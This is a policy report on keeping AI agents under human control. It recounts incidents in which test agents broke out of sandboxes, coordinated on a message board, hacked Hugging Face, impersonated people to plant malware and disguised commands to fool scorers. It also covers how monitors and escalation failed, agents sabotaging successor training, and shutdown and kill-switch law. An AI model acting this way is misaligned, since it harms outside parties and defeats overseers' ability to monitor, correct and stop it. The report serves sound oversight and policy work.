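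Escalation time is easy to misjudge because, as alerts become more frequent, it rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose one person needs an average of 15 minutes to review each alert, and every 1,000 agents set off two alerts an hour. In a standard queueing model with randomly timed alerts, the average time from an alert to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of alerts the person can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive in an hour.

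| Agents | Alerts an hour | Average time until someone has reviewed an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 1,500 | 3 | 1 hour |
| 1,900 | 3.8 | 5 hours |
| 2,000 | 4 | No limit, because the backlog keeps growing |

With 1,000 agents, the person is busy only half the time, but the delay would become unacceptable well before the number of agents reached 2,000.

### The UK institute's cyber tests

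The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with AI models. In July 2026 it ran a security challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used false identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project.

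This activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

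Outsiders had to protect themselves in the meantime. A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. A user warned publicly that the code contained malware, according to material from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The agent replied to that warning, so it was still running. But nothing suggests the user could tell whose agent it was, and there was no obvious way for the warning to reach the people who could stop the agent.

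The failure was in detection. AISI had no monitor built to watch these tests as they ran, and its general monitoring was triggered by the use of Tor, not by the attempted deception. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued until its run ended. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

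AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It doesn't know how likely agents are to behave this way outside these unusual conditions, and it is unsure whether these agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI is now building live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Staff have to justify giving agents internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because errors in some task instructions had led agents to believe this was impossible. It is auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

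### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident lasted longer, and staff had several chances to end it. The company trains and tests agents in isolated environments, where an internal server supplied the software packages they needed. OpenAI intended many of these agents to work alone and without internet access. According to its technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another on the server in May and then exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May.

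On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using a server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but staff expect to see hacking during a hacking test, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was.

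The server crashed on 4 July because the agents overloaded it. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. But the leaders overseeing the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

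Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at about a week.

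The alert that led to this discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

| | AISI | OpenAI, after restarting its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted activity begins | 25 July | 8 July, 00:06 UTC |
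| Alert | Morning of 28 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC |
| Detection time | About 3 days | About 11.5 days |
| From alert to action | All runs ended within about an hour | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping runs |

Neither organisation reports when someone with authority first understood the alert, so it is impossible to separate escalation time from response time.

The first failure at OpenAI was in escalation: the team in May and the responders in June had each found part of what leaders needed to know in July. The company is still reviewing why these findings did not lead to an earlier response. A leader who knew about all the warnings might have treated the crash as more than a faulty server, and would have had good reason to delay the restart.

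After the restart, detection failed. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, after its investigation had used the incident to improve the monitors. An earlier page would also have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently from the on-call staff in June.

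People had time to stop the agents, which took about 76 hours to get from the internet to Hugging Face's confidential data. But the agents spread quickly, so each hour of delay left responders with more to deal with. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about nine a minute, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

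One person spending 30 seconds on each of those posts would need about 583 hours to read them all. The three investigators (two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation) had six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What the UN panel concluded

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the OpenAI incident. On its page for the brief, the panel stresses that no human directed the agents' individual steps. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

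The panel draws two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards have not kept up with capabilities. Better monitoring and escalation would do much to fix that. The panel's graver concern is that training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Monitoring might then fail because the agents understand it and plan around it.

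Some evidence supports this second concern. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. Both findings may be correct, because an intact log can still contain a misleading command. The agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool people.

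The panel defines losing control of an autonomous AI system as no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop it. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for more than a week, but it could still stop them once it tried. The panel warns that this does not guarantee people could stop more capable agents. It does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is, and it offers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

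### OpenAI's half-hour limits

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

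Together, the limits allow up to an hour between a concern and a pause. If they had applied on 19 July, and if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, the runs would have stopped at about 13:00, before the time the agents reached the stored secrets, 14:43.

The more important change may be that, under the new rule, a run with a severe alert continues only if staff can show that nothing is wrong. In June, a test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule doesn't help with less severe alerts, and its time limit starts only when monitoring detects something. If the monitors miss the activity, OpenAI can meet both targets and still take 11 days to notice it.

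OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. These commitments all date from August 2026, and outside inspection is needed to establish how well they work.

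### The cost of false alarms

Monitoring is expensive even when it finds nothing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. False alarms also take up the time of the people who read alerts, and agents lose work while they are paused.

The false alarm rate has to be very low for people to keep up. Anthropic's automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A monitor with the same rate would raise 800 false alarms a day among the 1,000 agents, or about 33 an hour. If each took 15 minutes to review, nine people would have to be on duty at all hours. The queueing example had only 48 alerts a day, which would require a false alarm rate about 17 times lower. A monitor set to raise fewer alerts will usually miss more of the real problems.

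Whether staff should pause agents on an uncertain alert depends on how often alerts are genuine. If a pause costs *C* and prevents a harm of *H* when the alert is genuine, it is worthwhile on average when the chance of a genuine alert is greater than *C*/*H*. For a pause that costs $50,000 and a harm that would cost $5 million, that means more than one alert in 100 must be genuine. If two of the 48 daily alerts are genuine, or about 4%, staff should pause whenever they are unsure. They should investigate further before pausing if the same two are among 802 alerts, because only 0.25% are then genuine.

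A developer will tend to set this threshold too high, because every pause slows its own work while other people bear much of the harm. Hugging Face, for example, gained nothing from OpenAI's tests. An institute therefore has a reason to set the rule itself, at least for agents that could reach outside systems.

The amount of work lost to a pause also depends on how many agents it stops. Suppose staff cannot explain five alerts a day in time, and each leads to a two-hour pause. The developer loses 10 of its 24,000 daily agent-hours if each pause stops one agent, and 10,000, or about 42%, if each stops all 1,000. Pausing one agent loses far less work, but it would have done little about a message board with 1,200 participants. A reasonable compromise is to pause every agent that shares a system with the suspect one, and to keep those groups small from the start.

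### Requirements an institute could write

Monitoring should be a condition of starting a run. The developer would write down what the agents may do and which systems they may reach, and run a live monitor to detect anything outside those limits. The requirement must cover training and testing as well as everyday use, because both incidents happened in tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off. If the monitor fails, the agents should pause until it works again.

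Both incidents also suggest that a run deserves extra attention, or an early end, when it has been stuck on a task for a long time. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

Every alert needs a named recipient and a deputy. Two people should be on duty, one who knows the company's security and one who knows how its models behave, since OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing incident categories. Staff who notice something odd should be able to warn the same two people. Outsiders should be able to reach them too, so agents with internet access need to carry a contact address where the test allows it.

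All these warnings should go into a single register. Anyone who approves a restart would have to read the open entries and sign that they have. Under this rule, whoever approved the 7 July restart would have had to read the findings from May and June first.

Time limits work best if they depend on what someone has seen, because people on duty at night will not have time to debate how serious it is. A schedule might look like this:

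| What the monitor or a member of staff reports | Who receives the warning | If nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has left its permitted network or interfered with its monitoring | Both people on duty, at once | Software has already paused the agents, and they stay paused |
| Agents in separate runs are communicating, or an agent has used a credential that nobody gave it | Both people on duty, within five minutes | They pause every connected run after 30 minutes |
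| An agent behaves oddly inside its own environment | A named reader, the same day | The run continues, but a second report within a month moves up a row |

What OpenAI's staff saw in late May would belong in the top row, and the message board they found in June would belong in the middle one. Rules written after an incident will fit that incident, so an institute should expect to add rows. The last row matters for problems nobody has foreseen, because it prevents staff from repeatedly dismissing the same weak signal.

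The people on duty must be able to pause agents without asking a manager, who may be asleep or have a deadline to meet. Restarting should require someone more senior, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart gave OpenAI's agents the chance to break into another company. The developer should also promise not to penalise anyone who raises a false alarm in good faith. Pausing is only a first step, and shutting a system down permanently needs separate rules.

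Finally, developers should preserve records before they repair anything. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt its server, but it had saved the old server's storage first. The records should show the commands the computer ran, captured by software the agents cannot reach, because an agent's own transcript may be misleading. They should also show when the activity began, when the alert came, when someone read it, when someone with authority understood it, and when the agents stopped. An institute could then work out all three times and see which one to shorten.

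According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. An institute that receives these records from several developers could warn one about behaviour another has already seen. For this to work, developers would have to report near misses as well as breaches, including alerts after which staff let a run continue.

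## Keeping people in charge when AI does AI research

AI developers increasingly use agents to build their next models, and the same agents help write the monitors and tests that people use to supervise AI. Using agents this way makes mistakes harder to contain. The damage from a maintenance agent deleting the wrong files usually stays on the cluster, but if an agent makes a harmful choice while preparing training data, the next model may learn from it and then prepare the data for the model after that.

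In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) call the worst case a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence its successor's training so that the successor shares those goals. It could also sabotage the tests that would have revealed those goals. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no actual case. But a developer might not notice such a case, since standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

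Agents also produce far more work than people can read. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, it ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text they produced. This hardly mattered, because a computer could check the proof. But no program can check in the same way whether an agent chose the right experiment or a sensible training goal, so people have to judge from a summary, which an agent may have written.

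### Recursive self-improvement and handoff

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) define recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system proposes, makes, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Anthropic reports that its model Claude is not yet fully autonomous in any part of AI research the company measures. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues found experts divided about where the automation of AI research will lead. Some expect research to become fully automated and to accelerate so rapidly that people may be unable to follow it, while others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

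Handoff is the gradual delegation of AI research from staff to AI agents. It is complete when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect this to happen in 2027 or 2028. Their evidence comes mostly from developers' voluntary reports.

| What staff hand over | How far it had gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doing the work, such as writing code and preparing data | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic |
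| Reviewing the work | At Anthropic, people reviewed about 50 agent transcripts a week, out of an estimated 50 to 100 million |
| Choosing research questions and experiments | People still set the overall direction, but Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February |
| Authorising major steps, such as deployment | Senior staff still decided |

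"Led" means that agents do most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The 26% does not show that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions, although Pistillo and colleagues' summary treats it as a sign that they are. The review figure covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it excludes engineers who read their own agents' output. Fifty transcripts might be enough if monitors reliably picked the right ones, but Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, so its adequacy is unknown.

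### Five decisions to reserve for people

In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries suggested that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. Taken literally, this would cover every line of training code an agent writes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A more workable protocol would require human approval only for a few decisions that shape the next model or affect people's ability to supervise it. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to list these decisions publicly. They report that Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

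Starting or enlarging a training run commits a developer to a model whose abilities nobody can fully predict. The person approving it needs to see the planned compute, the source of the training data (including how much of it agents wrote or filtered), a forecast of the model's abilities, and evidence that existing safeguards would still work. The approval is only nominal if that person considers just the budget and doesn't also decide in advance when the run must pause, for instance if the model does much better than forecast. The approval should cap total compute, because otherwise an agent could enlarge a run through many additions too small to need approval.

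In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model learns to produce outputs that score highly, so changing the scoring rules changes what it learns to pursue, even though the change can look like a minor technical edit. The person approving the change needs to see the old and new rules side by side, with examples of the outputs whose scores change most. Someone who sees only a one-line summary such as "improve the helpfulness score" doesn't have enough information to make a real decision. The approver could also grade some examples before seeing the new scores, and ask for an explanation where their grades differ from those scores. This check matters more now that AI models often supply the scores.

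The most useful evidence for reviewing a change to monitoring code is a list of past alerts that the new version would have missed. A reviewer who only confirms that the code passes its tests may be relying on tests that an agent wrote. A real sign-off would require someone outside the team whose agents are being supervised to run the new version on records of earlier incidents. This risk has already arisen in practice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

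Requests to widen an agent's permissions often look reasonable one at a time. New access would nearly always help with the task, so approval on that basis alone is nominal. The person deciding also needs to see everything the agent can already reach, including through other agents it can coordinate with, and to approve the combined access with an end date. OpenAI's agents worked together through their message board, so one agent's access can be a poor guide to what a group could do.

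The decision to put a new model into internal use is probably the most important of the five. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage, when a misaligned model could run copies of itself without supervision or tamper with its successor. The person deciding needs test results for the version that staff will actually use, a list of tests that nobody ran, any signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and the permissions it would inherit from its predecessor. The sign-off is a formality if half the company is already using the model. Keeping the old model available makes it more realistic to refuse, because work can continue without the new one.

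People may have all this evidence and still defer to the agent. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so it is unclear how much the agents influenced them. But the result fits a pattern that *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes, in which "the AIs call the shots and the humans nod along". For the five reserved decisions, the person could write down an initial view before reading the agent's recommendation, and a colleague could prepare at least one of the options without the agent's help.

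Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge the work. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, includes a warning that reviews can still sound competent long after the reviewer has stopped being able to do equivalent work. A developer could guard against this by regularly having the people who make reserved decisions plan and run some experiments themselves. That would take time, and nobody yet knows how much practice is enough.

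### What developers would have to disclose

An institute cannot tell whether people still make these decisions unless developers report how they do their research. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly reports on automated AI research, modelled on the financial reports of listed companies. The reports would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people examine. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

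ARI gives three reasons for treating this subject separately. Automated research could speed up every other danger until standards and inspections can no longer keep up. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so it will be harder to set up reporting later. And companies hold the evidence that could settle whether self-improvement will accelerate out of control or stall, and they have reasons to keep it private. Most of each report would be confidential, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight.

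Each report would also have to say whether human oversight is "meaningful". One of ARI's conditions is that supervisors receive work slowly enough to assess each distinct automated research action. No developer with Anthropic's volume could meet this for every transcript, because reviewing 50 million transcripts a week would take more than 20,000 full-time reviewers, even at one minute each. The condition is still useful for disclosure, because developers would have to admit falling short. As a legal requirement, it would probably have to apply only to reserved decisions.

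Apollo's proposal, by Pistillo and colleagues, relies less on how much people read, which developers could increase by having them skim more transcripts. Developers would plant flaws in agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people and count how often people reject them. Developers would also report any line of research in which agents lead every task, because a company-wide average could hide it.

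Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI-led research, agent oversight and computing use. But voluntary disclosure has limits, even when outsiders get unusual access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Ginns and colleagues' summary, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about twice their historical rate, mostly because of AI's help with research.

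### Proposals to limit the pace

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the UK AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about automated AI research. They said recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

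Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that part of their evidence was the growing length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling every five months or less. Doubling every eight months means growing about threefold in a year, while doubling every five months means growing more than fivefold. These figures cover one capability and do not measure oversight, so the claim that oversight may fall behind is a judgement by people who test both.

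The day after the letter, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

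Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. If the model gives the correct word fragments in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A lower loss is better. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. At 2.1, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely text fragments.

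Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but criticised this one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another.

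The lack of a common scale seems easier to fix, since an outside body could run the same secret test set on every company's models. The gap between loss and capability is more serious, and means any limit would need a second measurement after reinforcement learning. Loss may still help someone decide whether to enlarge a training run, because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Neither measurement would show whether people can supervise the model, which is the condition for passing Altman and Brockman's first limit.

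### The cost of waiting for a person

The main objection to reserved decisions is that they slow a developer down while its rivals carry on. As agents get faster, these delays make up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a new model takes 110 days of work and five reserved decisions, each of which stops work for two days. The decisions take 10 of 120 days, or about 8%. If agents do the same work ten times as fast, it takes 11 days, and the decisions account for almost half of the 21-day total. A rival that skipped them would finish in about half the time.

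Pressure to remove such delays already exists. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to defer to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. It recommends handing over only when AI is slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research. If that is right, reserved decisions can delay the handover until developers have better evidence that their agents are trustworthy, and a protocol should specify the evidence that would justify giving up each one.

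One reply is for developers to slow down together. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which shows that a company can stop alone for a while but may not want to do so often. A game-theory paper summarised by Import AI (2026) models two firms and finds that the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race, and with high trust, an endless race becomes very unlikely. Real competition involves more than two firms, some of which answer to rival governments, but the model helps explain why a promise that nobody can check may change little.

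In September, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings don't affect decisions. Competition also makes checking harder. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies may be most reluctant to show rivals the evidence that would persuade them to trust each other.

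Rules that bind every developer partly solve this problem, because a government can receive the evidence in confidence and make all the companies wait. Some large companies now support binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. But a developer may make all five reserved decisions months before release, so a test at that point comes too late for them. National rules also don't bind foreign rivals. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, though he accepts that the world cannot wait until that year's summit in November.

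An institute can act on some of the five decisions without waiting for an agreement that covers them all. Requiring human approval for changes to monitors and permissions need not hold up much other research, so a single country could do it without putting its developers at much of a disadvantage. Large training runs are expensive and fairly rare, so a few days of review should be tolerable as long as each run still takes weeks or months. Delay sets a developer back most when a new model is ready for internal use, because the model could speed up every team's work. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to cut that review short, and a waiting period that applies to all of them would help most there.

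## Stopping a system and handling the emergency

Deploying a model is less dangerous if people can reverse the decision by stopping the model. This is more complicated than closing a program because thousands of copies may be running in several data centres, for customers as well as the developer's own staff. Some may be agents that have started other programs or hold passwords to other companies' systems.

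### What people have to switch off

A model acts only through inference, the computation that turns an input into the next piece of output, so the main step in stopping it is to end the programs that run inference on the developer's chips. This prevents new decisions, but it may not interrupt work that an agent has already started. For example, if an agent has launched a script to delete files, the script can finish deleting them without the model.

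A full stop therefore takes several other steps. The developer has to cut user access by closing the accounts and interfaces customers use to reach the model, and turn off any software that automatically replaces stopped copies. It also has to revoke credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to shut agents out of other systems, although some keys keep working until they expire unless those systems refuse them. Finally, it has to isolate machines by cutting their network connections, so that programs still running on them cannot reach anything else.

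The developer also needs to preserve the weights and logs so that investigators can find out what happened. Turning a machine off erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of what a program was doing. If isolation has already contained the damage, responders can copy the memory first. If the agent is still destroying something, they should stop it at once, even if that erases the memory. The saved weights are a working copy of a system judged dangerous, so they should be kept in encrypted storage that no agent can reach and no person can open alone.

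None of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation. An instruction to stop works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Lemkin's agent deleted a database despite an instruction to change nothing, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* cites research in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown. Cutting off a model's chips or network works whether the model has misunderstood an instruction or is resisting it.

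Even this kind of stop can fail if agents can reach the controls. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July, and they might have been able to interfere with a stop command that ran through it. The controls therefore need their own machines and credentials. They should also fail safe, so that damaging the stop mechanism disconnects the system. For example, the model could run only while a server under human control keeps renewing a short-lived permit. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests something similar for robots, built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. A fault in the permit server would halt everything, so the developer would need a spare.

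### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of this "open-weight" model. The developer can withdraw the download, and governments can press cloud companies to stop running the model, but neither step stops copies on private machines. Somani and colleagues add that open models are harder to watch for warning signs, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

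Legislators have usually limited shutdown duties to models that a developer still controls. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose information about shutting down models under their control, but not to maintain the ability to do so. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain that ability.

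Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control every copy. The decision to publish therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as any other irreversible action. The people approving it should see test results for the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. After publication, an emergency plan can only make misuse harder, for instance by warning likely targets and asking cloud companies to look for dangerous copies.

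### How the American government stopped Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model with hundreds of millions of potential users. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

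A government order can be only as selective as the developer's controls. If a developer can cut access by country, account, tool or type of request, officials can restrict a system without stopping it completely.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including older and weaker models of its own. The company has a stake in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the suspension took very little away from attackers.

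The government had used export controls, which were not designed for shutting down AI systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) said the government had to "awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu has proposed a law written for that purpose.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. At the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

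The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could revise these definitions by rule.

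There are four kinds of "covered incident", all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
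- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. The bill's definition is much broader than Bengio and colleagues' because it doesn't require serious harm or difficulty in regaining control. The deletion of Lemkin's database might count as loss of control under the bill if the agent ran on a large enough model.

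Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider graduated measures when writing the detailed rules, from throttling (slowing the system or limiting its use) to full shutdown.

Once DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, it would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order a response in proportion to how serious and immediate the incident is. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own records, because a company could honestly report a shutdown while a forgotten copy was still running.

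The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, so a company with a good case could lose weeks of business.

Breaking the law would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay. But DHS could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which a large company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

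### A model used only inside the company

A model that a company uses only internally would probably fall outside the bill, because it earns nothing directly and no outside customer can use it. A company that qualified as a covered entity through another product might still have to be able to shut down its internal model, because the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". But Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties.

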